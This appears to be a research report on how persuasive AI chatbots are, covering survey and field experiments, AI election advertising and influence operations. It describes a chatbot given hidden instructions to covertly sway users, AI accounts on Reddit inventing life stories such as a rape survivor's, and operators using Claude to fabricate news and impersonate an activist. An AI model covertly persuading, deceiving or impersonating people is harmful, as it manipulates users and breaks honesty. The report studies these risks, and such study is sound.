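Making more claims might be more persuasive for at least three reasons, which the expert study cannot distinguish. Each claim may add a little, people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. The last possibility would also help explain why giving a model information about someone in advance makes it only slightly more persuasive, since a model that makes 37 claims has less need to predict which one will work.

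The loss of accuracy is a tendency in the models tested so far, and developers may be able to avoid it. Supervised fine-tuning made open models more accurate without making them less persuasive. In the expert study, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate. Accuracy alone would not make the persuasion fair, because arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission", as Rand says in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026).

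### How long the effects last

One month after the first of the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues asked 2,782 of their participants for their views again, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a margin of error from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero.

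Most of the loss probably comes early. If an effect shrank to 40% of its size every month, only about 1% would remain after five months, but about 14% of the AI's effect remained. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and issues. The small remaining effect suggests that some participants really changed their minds, because people who had only given the answer they thought the researchers wanted would have had little reason to repeat it months later.

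The effect on giving did not last. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, participants received another £1 bonus and could again donate part of it. Neither the conversations with the AI nor those with the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much participants gave this time.

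## What do images, voices and video add?

Images, voices and video can carry a message to people who would not read it, but there is little evidence on whether they make AI more persuasive than it is in writing. Most experiments on AI persuasion use text, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that their study of expert persuaders did too. Text matters in politics, since campaigns send billions of text messages each election cycle and parties in India and Brazil use WhatsApp heavily. But results from text chats cannot show how well a cloned voice or a fabricated video would work.

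### What a fair comparison would need

Some experiments have compared AI with video, but the conditions differed in several ways at once. Chen and colleagues compared chatbots that wrote text with campaign videos in which a person spoke. A March 2025 experiment in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) had the same design. Participants either watched a video of a person arguing for a policy (30 seconds for the minimum wage, 43 seconds for immigration) or chatted with an AI for up to 500 seconds. Any difference in effect could come from the medium, the speaker, the length or the chance to reply. The second advertising experiment by Meguellati and colleagues has a similar limitation, because its advertisements differed in both words and pictures.

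To measure what a voice adds, researchers would have to give randomly chosen groups the same script in two forms:

contribution of the voice = effect of the script when spoken − effect of the script when written

Comparing a synthetic voice with a human recording of the same script would also show whether it matters that the voice is artificial.

A voice might make a chatbot less persuasive if models persuade mainly by supplying a lot of information, because most adults read faster than people usually speak. The unrestricted AI in the study of expert persuaders wrote roughly 1,900 words per conversation, which would take more than 12 minutes to say at 150 words a minute, a common speaking rate. A pleasant voice might make up for the slower delivery by keeping people listening or winning their trust, but the text experiments can't show whether it would.

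### Attention, proof, trust and reach

Images, voices and video could help a persuader in at least four ways: by attracting attention, by seeming to prove that something happened, by using the trust people place in a familiar face or voice, and by reaching people who read little. The evidence for each is different.

Some evidence suggests that AI video attracts attention. *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026) reports that an AI-generated advertisement showing an American Senate candidate in a dress, singing about transgender children, drew millions of views. View counts don't show how many people watched to the end or how many would have read the same joke as text.

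Apparent proof is probably the most worrying of the four. A fabricated video seems to show a politician saying something that a written post could only claim they said. In a Scripps News poll reported by Rafferty (2026), 43% of American voters said that AI advertisements had fooled them during the 2026 campaign. This figure does not measure how well people can tell synthetic media from real recordings, because people who never discovered that they had been fooled would have answered no, and some who answered yes may have been only briefly confused.

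A proper test shows people a mixture of real and synthetic clips and counts both kinds of mistake. Suppose a viewer calls 80% of the fake clips fake, but also 60% of the real ones. On an even mixture her accuracy is (80% + 40%) / 2 = 60%, only 10 points better than guessing, because she distrusts most clips, real or fake. Such distrust is also harmful in itself. In *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026), Travis Ridout, a political scientist who co-directs the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks American political advertising, says that voters may be tempted to stop believing anything. He also thinks that people may absorb a false claim from an advertisement even when they recognise it as AI-made. Both are an expert's expectations rather than measurements.

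There is evidence that operators try to exploit people's trust in a face or voice, but little evidence that they succeed. A network that Anthropic linked to the Iranian opposition group MEK made animated avatars with Persian audio to promote the group's political programme. It styled them to look like average Iranians and hid the fact that they were AI-generated. Viewers did not know these faces, so the avatars relied on resemblance to the audience. The network also impersonated a real activist whom its targets did know, but in writing, by having Claude copy his style from about 8,400 Telegram posts. Impersonating someone therefore does not always require imitating the sound of their voice. Anthropic could not confirm how much genuine engagement the network's accounts drew.

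The claim that spoken messages extend an operation's reach needs the least evidence, because a written message cannot persuade someone who cannot read it. It remains uncertain how many such people an operation reaches and whether they believe what they hear.

### Fake news for people who read little

One person in the Gaibandha District of Bangladesh built an influence operation aimed at rural Awami League supporters with limited literacy. Anthropic found that the operator used Claude to invent news in Bengali that favoured the party, which has been out of power since the 2024 uprising, and attacked its opponents. The operator intended to present the stories as videos and livestreams on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok.

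The operator used a custom program to prompt Claude for fixed batches of 15 headlines, 3 detailed stories and 15 image descriptions. Claude does not generate images, so the operator probably gave the descriptions to another company's model. The material went into shared folders, and the operator converted it to audio and video. A second program queued the videos on YouTube on a schedule set a month ahead. Once set up, the system needed little human attention. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image descriptions, equivalent to 100 batches.

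The operator tailored this content to a whole group without needing to know anything about individual viewers. The instructions called for stories that were "hot and aggressive" and simple enough "so even village people understand". Some of the stories accused opponents of being foreign agents or of wanting Taliban-style government. A language model can keep the vocabulary simple and the tone constant over hundreds of such stories. Converting them to speech and pictures meant that viewers did not need to read. A propagandist could have done the same with a presenter and a video editor, so the technology mainly saved labour, as it did for the surveillance agencies.

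As in some of the surveillance cases, each company may have seen only part of the work. The image model's provider may have received only requests for pictures, many of which could look harmless without the stories.

The operator wrote that "no one knows the news is fake", but there is no independent evidence of what viewers believed. Anthropic found matching videos on several Bangladeshi channels across all three platforms but could not identify every channel. It found no evidence that the content reached an audience beyond those accounts, and no proof that the party directed or paid for the work.

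### AI advertisements in the 2026 midterms

American campaigns used AI-made video on a much larger scale, and mostly did not hide who paid for it. The Wesleyan Media Project found less than $50,000 of spending on such advertisements in the 2024 campaigns. The table shows how quickly its counts rose for the 2026 midterm elections.

| Count up to | Advertisements | Spending | Without an AI disclaimer | From the Republican side |
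|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 33 | about $20 million | 52% | 70% |
| Early September | 164 | just under $80 million | 69% | 80% |
| 11 October | 220 | $137 million | 73% | 81% |

The May figures on disclosure and party come from the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, and the September ones from its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). The October count, which covered advertisements in 34 states, comes from *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026). After the election, the journalism institute Poynter put the total at $187 million and said 90% of the advertisements came from Republican-affiliated groups, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026).

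The 90% figure fits the October data better as a share of spending than as a share of the number of advertisements. The Republican share of spending was already 88% in October, while the Republican share of advertisements was 81%. To raise the share of advertisements to 90%, the campaigns would have had to add about 200 more after 11 October, all of them Republican.

Despite these large sums, AI-made video was still a small part of political advertising. In the two weeks to 11 October, advertisers spent $463 million on Senate races alone, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026). The counts also cover very different uses of AI, which may range from replacing stock footage of a handshake to showing an opponent giving a speech that never took place.

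The Wesleyan researchers find AI advertisements by looking for disclaimers, following news reports and watching for signs of AI in the pictures. They say this method must miss some. The missed advertisements are unlikely to carry a disclaimer, which would have made them easy to find, so the true rate of disclosure is probably lower than the 27% recorded in October. In September, advertisements without a disclaimer accounted for 78% of spending, which was more than their share of the advertisements.

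It isn't clear how much difference more disclosure would make. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some of them that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no information about the author. The messages moved opinion by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the label made no significant difference. Labels might matter more for fabricated videos, which the experiment did not test. An argument is equally good or bad whoever wrote it, but a fabricated video works partly by making people think that an event took place, and a label that viewers notice and believe could remove that impression.

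Voters object most strongly to deceptive uses of AI. In a survey that Greenwood describes, 95% of likely voters said it was unacceptable for a campaign to use AI to show an opponent saying something they never said, and 84% objected to a campaign generating a voice that sounds like its own candidate. If viewers catch a campaign doing either, it may lose support, which would reduce whatever it gained from the deception.

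The AI-generated advertisements do not seem to have decided the elections. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reports that Republican strategists, after their party's heavy losses, think campaigns are still learning how to use the technology. The losses are weak evidence about the advertisements' effect, because Republicans might have done worse without them. Simply comparing places with and without AI advertisements would also mislead, because campaigns spend most where they expect a close race. A campaign could measure the effect by randomly assigning areas to receive an AI version of an advertisement, a conventional version or neither, which would also separate the effect of AI from the effect of advertising in general.

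Spending on AI video is also weak evidence of targeting, because a broadcast advertisement reaches everyone watching the channel, whether or not it was made with AI. This may change, because the data AI companies gathered during the campaign will help them aim future advertisements at very specific audiences, Javaid (2026) predicts in *Postmortem of AI ads*.

### When the audience is a model

People increasingly let AI models read product pages, compare offers and recommend a choice. A seller may gain more by persuading the model than the customer. Qiu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *MMPERSUADE*, tested whether images and video make models easier to persuade. They started with 450 written dialogues, divided equally between selling, changing opinions or habits, and spreading misinformation. They then used AI tools to create 62,160 images and 4,756 videos to go with the dialogues. The images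 included posters, memes, infographics and screenshots of online discussions.

Six models then played the person being persuaded. In one scenario, a man who prefers Starbucks hears a friend's arguments for a local coffee shop. Each model received arguments in one of three forms: text alone, text with a written description of an image, or text with the image or video itself. The persuader's messages came from a fixed collection and did not adapt to the model's replies, so that a better line of argument in one version could not distort the comparison.

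For selling and for opinions, GPT-4o rated the model's agreement from 1 to 5 after every turn, and a rating of 4 or more counted as convinced. For misinformation, the researchers used only claims that the model had judged correctly at the start. They then checked, outside the conversation, whether the false answer had become more probable than the true one. The final score rewards both early and strong persuasion:

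score = *P* / log<sub>2</sub>(*T* + 1)

Here *T* is the turn at which the model was first convinced, and *P* is the strength of its agreement from 0 to 1. A model that reaches 4 out of 5 at the third turn scores 0.8 / 2 = 0.4, and one that is never convinced scores 0. The table gives the average for the six models. The misinformation scores use a different measure, so they are comparable only within their own row.

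| Type of persuasion | Text alone | Text and description | Text and image or video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling | 0.281 | 0.361 | 0.428 |
| Opinions and habits | 0.305 | 0.392 | 0.451 |
| Misinformation | 0.112 | 0.156 | 0.254 |

Pictures made the models easier to persuade in every row, and more than doubled the score for misinformation. For selling and for opinions, a written description of the picture alone produced more than half of the gain, so much of the benefit came from having extra content. For misinformation, the description produced less than a third of the gain, so the picture itself seems to have served as evidence. Pictures also strengthened false claims that appealed to credibility or logic, but hardly changed the effect of emotional appeals.

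Qiu and colleagues rewrote the text to fit the pictures, so the wording was not identical in the three versions, which weakens the comparison. The results also come from models, and people may respond to pictures differently.

The researchers also varied how firmly the simulated customer preferred the original product. As the preference went from weak to strong, the average score fell by about 0.10 both with text alone and with images, so a firm preference protected the models by about the same amount in absolute terms. The researchers concluded that images weaken the effect of a strong preference, which is true in proportion, since the score fell by 39% with text alone and by 25% with images.

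Qiu and colleagues repeated the selling test with three of the models acting as a user's assistant instead of as the customer. When they told the assistant to keep strictly to the user's stated preference, images gave the persuader no real advantage over text with GPT-4o (−0.014) or Llama 4 Maverick (0.002). With Gemini 2.5 Pro the advantage was still 0.109, although that model had been one of the two hardest to persuade by any means. When the assistant could change its choice in response to better arguments, images helped the persuader with all three models. This is a problem for anyone designing a shopping assistant, because a useful one should be open to better products, and a seller's images can exploit that openness.

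## Do the effects hold outside experiments?

The effects appear to be much smaller outside experiments, mainly because few people have a long persuasive conversation with a model unless someone pays them to. The best evidence is an eight-week field experiment by Velez and colleagues, in which a chatbot that covertly argued about a policy shifted opinion only about a tenth as much as one open conversation did. Similarly, when campaigns used chatbots to text American voters in 2026, only one or two in every hundred people replied. But a small average effect can still matter in a close election, and some people ask chatbots for political advice on their own initiative.

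### Eight weeks with a covert persuader

In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Velez and colleagues studied what a company could achieve by steering its users more subtly. They built a general-purpose chatbot with web search and voice features, and in the summer of 2026 they emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Only 4,423 people enrolled, about one in 1,100, although the study paid participants.

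Participants spent four weeks getting used to the chatbot and could import their preferences from an assistant they already had. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 active users to three groups.

| Group | People | Chatbot during the eight weeks | Conversation in the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert persuasion | 1,422 | Hidden instruction to argue against the user's view | Neutral subject |
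| Open persuasion | 632 | Ordinary | Argued openly against the user's view |
| Control | 1,106 | Ordinary | Neutral subject |

The researchers chose universal basic income as the subject because few Americans have firm views on it and because it comes up naturally in conversations about jobs and money. The chatbot had hidden instructions to make its case in one or two sentences, at most once per conversation, and only where the point fitted the conversation.

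The researchers expected almost everyone in the covert group to encounter the subject, but after five weeks only a third had. So they added an economics story to the daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page for all three groups. By the end, 60% of the covert group had encountered the subject. Without these changes, reaching that share would have taken about 11 more weeks. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, even though the researchers paid participants $4 for every week in which they had at least ten.

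Even so, covert persuasion shifted attitudes by only 0.034 standard deviations (1 percentage point on a yes-or-no vote), compared with 0.36 (21 percentage points) for the open conversation. Seven weekly surveys during the eight weeks found no detectable effect and no sign that one was building.

### Why the covert effect was so small

Rare exposure explains only part of the tenfold gap. Among people who completed the final survey, the hidden instruction raised the share who had heard the chatbot argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the instruction affected only the people who heard the argument, then

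effect on those who heard it = 0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

This is about a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. Rare exposure therefore accounts for a factor of two, and something else must account for the remaining factor of five.

One likely cause is brevity, since a covert conversation contained a median of 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open one. Another is delay, because most people had heard the covert argument days or weeks before the final survey, while the open group answered immediately after their conversation. The estimated effect was 0.099 among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the subject in the previous 24 hours, and 0.059 among those with an opening in the previous seven days. The researchers did not assign people to these groups at random, so the comparison only suggests that the effect fades quickly.

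Weak models did not cause the gap. In a separate test with single open conversations, the platform's two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, shifted views on the same policy by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations. Differences between participants don't explain the gap either, because random assignment made the groups alike.

Covert persuasion worked better when people had a reason to discuss the subject. In a pilot, the researchers told the chatbot to present social media as good for mental health to some participants and to give others a balanced account, then paid everyone to discuss social media with it. The one-sided version shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations. The effect fell to 0.10 three weeks later and was 0.03, indistinguishable from zero, by the final survey, about nine weeks after the researchers removed the instructions.

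A company could have its chatbot raise the subject more often or argue harder, but then more users would notice. Even with the cautious instruction, people in the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, by at most about 0.13 points on five-point scales. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But they trusted it about as much as other users did and sent about as many messages, so the experiment is only weak evidence that covert persuasion would drive customers away.

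### What the experiment isolates

The three groups used the same chatbot with the same features, so the experiment isolates the effect of a hidden instruction in an assistant that people use for other things. It provides much less evidence about a chatbot that contacts people for a campaign, or about people who ask a chatbot how to vote.

Some parts of the design probably made the covert effect larger than it would be in ordinary use. The researchers picked an issue on which opinions should be easy to move, paid people to talk, and added features that created openings for persuasion. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on a polarised issue or in a prominent election. Other parts of the design probably made the effect smaller, because the instruction was cautious, nobody had trained the models to persuade, and participants knew from the start that they might encounter persuasive information.

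The researchers also tested only one issue at a time. A company that wanted to favour a party could slightly tilt its chatbot's answers on many issues, and the effects might add up. Velez and colleagues argue that this would be easier to catch, since outsiders can repeatedly ask a chatbot the same questions and check whether its answers change. That depends on the chatbot giving auditors the same answers it gives other users, which is less certain if it adapts to what it knows about each user.

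### The attention argument

Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, expects this difficulty to limit beneficial uses too, such as helping people quit smoking.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and concludes that persuasion in studies does not carry over to the real world. He argues that experiments test models under unusually easy conditions. Participants have already agreed to a long, informative conversation, whereas a canvasser has to get people to listen first. Participants also tend to trust the model, and their willingness to take part suggests that they do not hold their beliefs very strongly.

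The field experiment supports the point about attention better than the point about weak beliefs. The covert and open groups contained the same kinds of people, so weak beliefs cannot explain why the effect in one group was ten times the effect in the other. Weak beliefs could still have made both effects larger than they would be among the public, especially since so few of the people invited took part.

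Estimated costs support the same conclusion. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 with traditional campaigning, including the cost of reaching people. The estimated saving is only 25% to 52% because, although a model writes its side of the conversation for almost nothing, a campaign still has to pay to find someone who will listen.

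### How many voters reply to a campaign's chatbot

Text messages are a direct test of the attention argument, since voters can ignore them. A person usually writes the first message, and the model takes over if the voter replies, according to NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*. The campaign gives the model approved material and instructions on how to use it. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia who used the technology, told CBS News that he was "personally pretty against AI" but wanted voters to feel that his campaign was listening (*Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, 2026).

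Tadepalli, citing CBS News, reports that only 1.7% of the voters one campaign targeted replied to its chatbot, and that 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. He does not name the campaign.

| Sender | Messages | Replies | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign cited by Tadepalli | Number not given | Number not given | 1.7% of voters |
| Defend Our Courts, Wisconsin | Over 1.1 million people | Over 10,000 | About 0.9% of people |
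| Vector Political, several campaigns | 2.5 million texts | 20,000 to 30,000 conversations | 0.8% to 1.2% of texts |

The Wisconsin figures come from Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). Defend Our Courts, a group supporting the liberal candidate Chris Taylor, sent the messages to people it had identified as undecided. Taylor won easily, so the result is not evidence that the texts worked.

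Vector Political, a firm that sells AI texting, gives a higher response rate than its own totals seem to support. NPR reports that 5% to 10% of people respond, and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. But the firm's totals are 2.5 million texts and 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one conversation per 100 texts. The difference may be because the firm texts each person several times. If each person received five texts, the firm texted 500,000 people, and the response rate would be 4% to 6%.

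All these numbers come from people who were selling the technology or using it to win. A reply may also just be a request to stop. But a reply can be valuable even if the conversation persuades nobody, because the chatbot records what the voter cares about. NPR describes companies using such information to shape later messages, and a campaign could also use it to decide whom to contact again.

### From one conversation to an electorate

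The attention argument can be written as a product:

effect on a population = share reached × share who engage × average effect on those who engage

Suppose that a campaign texts everyone in a population, that 1.7% engage, and that each conversation is as effective as the open one in the field experiment. The effect is

1 × 0.017 × 21 = 0.36 percentage points

The campaign would gain about 36 supporters for every 10,000 people it texted.

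This is an illustration, not an estimate, because the two figures come from different people in different situations. The 1.7% had replied to an unsolicited text, while the 21 points came from paid volunteers who discussed a policy with few committed opponents and gave their opinion straight afterwards. Most of a conversation's effect disappears within months, and voters are probably harder to move on a candidate they already know. Many replies also don't become full conversations. If only 15% did, and the other people who replied did not change their views, the result would fall to 0.05 points. The calculation also leaves out anyone who was influenced by the first text but did not reply.

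In this product, the 21-point effect could grow less than fivefold, even with a perfect persuader, because it cannot exceed 100 points. The share of people who engage could in principle grow almost sixtyfold. Getting ten times as many people to talk to a model would therefore add more to a campaign's results than making the model more persuasive.

### Why election results cannot settle the question

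Tadepalli also looks for signs of AI persuasion in the results of the 2026 midterm elections. He argues that if AI messages had changed many minds, the Republicans, who bought most of the AI advertising, should have benefited from a late swing that the polls partly missed. Instead, the polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races.

But a polling error has several possible causes. Final polls already include anyone a campaign persuaded in September, so an error could reveal persuasion only if it happened in the last days. In *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, Morris (2026) notes that polls in the final three weeks had Democrats about 9 points ahead nationally, while the party was on course to win the House vote by about 14. He attributes most of the difference to the models pollsters use to predict which respondents will vote. If he is right,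 the error is weak evidence about whether anybody changed their mind.

A political scientist quoted in *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections* (Stevenson, 2026) makes the more general point that a gap between polls and results can mean that something happened late or that the polls were wrong. An AI effect of 0.36 points would be undetectable within a polling error of four or five points. For the same reasons, nobody can credit the Democrats' victories to chatbots, although Democratic campaigns used them too.

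A randomised test would be better evidence, but a simple one would have to be very large. Suppose a campaign texts a random half of its list and then surveys both halves. It would need answers from about 300,000 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.36 percentage points when opinion is evenly split. An effect that small could easily exist without anyone having measured it.

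The campaign could measure the effect more cheaply by randomising people after they reply. If it gave half of the repliers a persuasive conversation and the other half a neutral one, about 90 survey answers from each group would be enough to detect an effect of 21 points. It could then multiply the measured effect by the share of voters who reply.

### Close elections and repeated exposure

Velez and colleagues say that effects as small as theirs could matter in a close election. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly six million. A shift of 0.36 percentage points among that many voters would be more than 20,000 votes. But many other things could also have decided a race that close, including the weather and the design of a ballot paper. Opposing campaigns can also use the same tools, and their effects would then partly cancel out.

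Repetition could matter more. In the field experiment, participants' earlier conversations differed in how many openings they suggested for raising the subject. Participants with the most openings heard the argument more than twice as often as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. They still heard it less than twice on average, so the result does not show what daily exposure would do.

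The social media pilot gives a rough idea of what repetition could achieve. About 58% of its effect remained after three weeks. If a chatbot repeated the conversation every three weeks, if each one added as much as the first, and if 58% of the accumulated effect always survived until the next, the total would level off at

1 / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 2.4

times the effect of a single conversation. The real figure would probably be lower, because people hearing the same case for the fifth time have less to learn from it. Under these assumptions, repetition mainly prevents an effect from fading and does not increase it without limit.

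### People who ask for advice

Someone who asks a chatbot how to vote is already paying attention. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reports that millions of Americans use AI for election information, and that chatbots have recommended candidates and made mistakes about voting. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a voter who was undecided in the Los Angeles mayoral primary but wanted to stop the Republican, Spencer Pratt. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over a city council member.

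Such conversations are a small share of the total. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of one week in late September 2026, when about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. They add that people who discuss politics with a chatbot are probably the most politically engaged, and that these people's views are the hardest to change. That seems right for people who want to argue about immigration, but less likely for people who ask whom to vote for. A recommendation could have the most influence in races for minor offices, where many voters know nothing about the candidates.

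A campaign cannot choose what these chatbots answer, but it can try to influence the material they draw on. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes a study that recommended, for this reason, that campaigns state their candidates' positions more clearly online. The study also found that chatbots frequently cited YouTube clips of old interviews. A campaign that follows this advice is trying to influence the model's answers, hoping that voters will ask it questions.

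### The unauthorised experiment on Reddit

Users of Change My View, a Reddit forum, post an opinion and ask others to argue against it. Between late 2024 and early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI accounts to post more than 1,700 comments there without telling the users or the moderators. Some accounts posed as people with relevant experience, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. For some comments, a model first inferred the recipient's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts.

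Forum users award a mark called a delta to a comment that changes their view. In a draft of their results, the researchers reported that the AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human comments. Comments tailored to the recipient earned deltas at about the same rate as generic ones, roughly 18% and 17%. After the moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, it drew strong criticism and the researchers decided not to publish.

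The experiment shows that undisclosed AI comments can compete with human replies for attention on a real forum, where nobody is paid to read them. Neither the survey experiments nor the field experiment tested this. But everyone who could award a delta for their own post had asked to hear opposing arguments, so the results do not apply to people who have not. A delta is a public courtesy as well as a report of a changed mind, and nobody measured whether the change lasted.

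The comparison with humans is weak too. The human average includes comments that were hasty or posted after the discussion had moved on, while the AI accounts wrote a full argument each time. The AI accounts could also invent life stories to suit their arguments, so the draft's results cannot separate the effect of the arguments' quality from the effect of the lies.

The Zurich experiment was more realistic than the one by Velez and colleagues partly because its subjects did not know about it. Velez and colleagues obtained consent and warned participants about persuasive content, which may have reduced the effect they measured. The Zurich researchers avoided that problem by deceiving people who had not consented. Some of these people were discussing painful subjects with an account whose personal experience of those subjects was invented.

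### Companions and selection

A chatbot that someone talks to every day for company would easily get their attention, and they might trust it more than any campaign. The field experiment offers only a hint that such trust makes persuasion more effective. The covert effect was 0.060 standard deviations among people who had trusted the chatbot beforehand and 0.021 among those who had not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Four weeks of weekly tasks also do not create the attachment that some people feel to a companion they have used for a year. A companion that began to push a political view might lose the user's trust, but it could also raise the subject at a much better time than a stranger sending a text could.

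Selection could also reduce the number of messages a campaign needs to send. Suppose it texts a million people, 17,000 of them engage, and 21% of those change their answer, which is 3,570 people. If a model could identify those 17,000 in advance from what they had posted, the campaign would gain the same 3,570 supporters with less than 2% of the messages. The effect on the population would still be 0.36 percentage points. This makes persuasion cheaper but does not increase the number of people who engage, unless the campaign spends the savings on reaching more people or on approaching the same ones more effectively.

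It would also have to select people who are both willing to talk and open to persuasion. Defend Our Courts texted people it had identified as undecided, and 99% of them did not reply. Many of the people most eager to talk may already support the candidate.

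## What have influence operations gained from these models?

Influence operations have mostly gained cheap labour from AI models. Operators use them to profile targets, write and translate posts, plan campaigns and grade staff. Most of the operations that Anthropic and OpenAI exposed in 2026 still seem to have found few real readers. The ones that spread furthest got their content into news outlets or onto a radio station with an existing audience.

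### The Breakout Scale

Both companies rate operations on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo, now principal investigator at OpenAI, created for the Brookings Institution in 2020. An operation breaks out when people outside it start to pass on its content.

| Category | How far the content has spread |
|---|---|
| One | One platform, no breakout |
| Two | Several platforms without breakout, or one platform with it |
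| Three | Several platforms, with breakout to several communities |
| Four | Mainstream media |
| Five | Celebrities or other prominent people repeat it |
| Six | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence |

The scale measures spread rather than persuasion, so an investigator can apply it without knowing what anyone believed. However, a higher category doesn't always mean a larger audience. An article on a regional news site can put an operation in Category Four even if hardly anyone reads it, while an operation whose social media posts get 150,000 views may stay in Category Three.

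The scale is also a poor measure of operations aimed at a few powerful people. One operator, whom Anthropic linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates, ghost-wrote testimony for two speakers at the UN Human Rights Council and compiled files on members of the European Parliament. If the testimony had swayed a handful of diplomats, the operation might have achieved its aim without reaching the public. Anthropic rated the operation Category Three because it was active on several social media platforms.

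### Choosing targets

A network that Anthropic linked to the Iranian opposition group MEK is the clearest example of an influence operation choosing people by what they write. Its operators scraped more than 500 social media channels to build profiles of people inside Iran. They grouped them by city, age, occupation, political alignment and arrest history, probably to tailor messages to each group.

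As far as Anthropic knows, the people who chatted with the network's imitation of a real activist did not realise that AI was involved. The operators then analysed about 51,944 archived messages from these conversations and produced psychological profiles of dozens of people. If they profiled 50 people, each profile would draw on an average of about 1,000 messages. These may include things people would tell a friend but not post in public. Such profiles could endanger people who have arrest records, even if the network persuaded nobody.

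The operators did not always tailor what they sent. The impersonation accounts sent an invented news headline to more than 30 contacts at once.

A platform for manipulating Malaysian elections selected its targets mainly by demography. Anthropic traced it to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company that sold access to it. The developers used Claude to build a system that concentrated on divisions over race, religion and royalty, and profiled voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies using census data, electoral data and millions of voter records. Such data can show which constituencies have many voters of a given religion, but not what a particular voter is worried about.

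The platform was also poorly equipped to reach the voters it had profiled. It had about 1,000 fake accounts on X, or four to five per constituency, but posts on X are not shown only to one constituency's voters. It also had a fake news site, "Malaysia Pulse". One request was for a million artificial views on the prime minister's account. Artificial views can make a politician look popular without any voter seeing the post. They may do more to convince a paying client that the service works than to influence voters. The platform's own dashboards recorded figures in the millions, which Anthropic could not verify.

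### Writing and translation

The largest measured gain is in the volume of writing. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency that used Claude to write articles and rewrite the work of journalists. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. At an hour per article, one person would have needed about five years of full-time work to write them.

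The agency could also produce several versions of the same story cheaply. It rewrote some stories with opposite political slants for different audiences and added political angles to stories that had none. Anthropic found signs that one or more customers had an interest in the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda, but could not identify them. Only 318 of the articles, or 3.6%, focused on Congo. Many of the rest may have served other clients or made the sites look like working newsrooms.

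Investigators connected the French sites through their shared hosting, although Goldstein and colleagues had expected machine-written text to make campaigns harder to discover. The timing of the articles also exposed the link between the sites, which published almost identical pieces about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other on 11 September 2025.

Better translation can help an operation hide its origins. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) exposed operators in Russia who were promoting the International Burke Institute, supposedly a community of experts in Israel. One article on the institute's website called Germany's "traffic-light coalition" the "Svetofor coalition", using the word for "traffic light" in Russian and some other Slavic languages. The article did not come from OpenAI's models and had probably gone through a machine translator.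 When the operators used ChatGPT for social media posts, they told it to remove any linguistic clues that they were Russian.

Fluent English can also help an operation get its articles past editors. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (OpenAI, October 2026) describes an Iranian operation called "Bogus Bylines", whose operators used ChatGPT to improve long articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran, and to write pitches to editors under seven invented names. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that nearly 100 articles appeared in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers.

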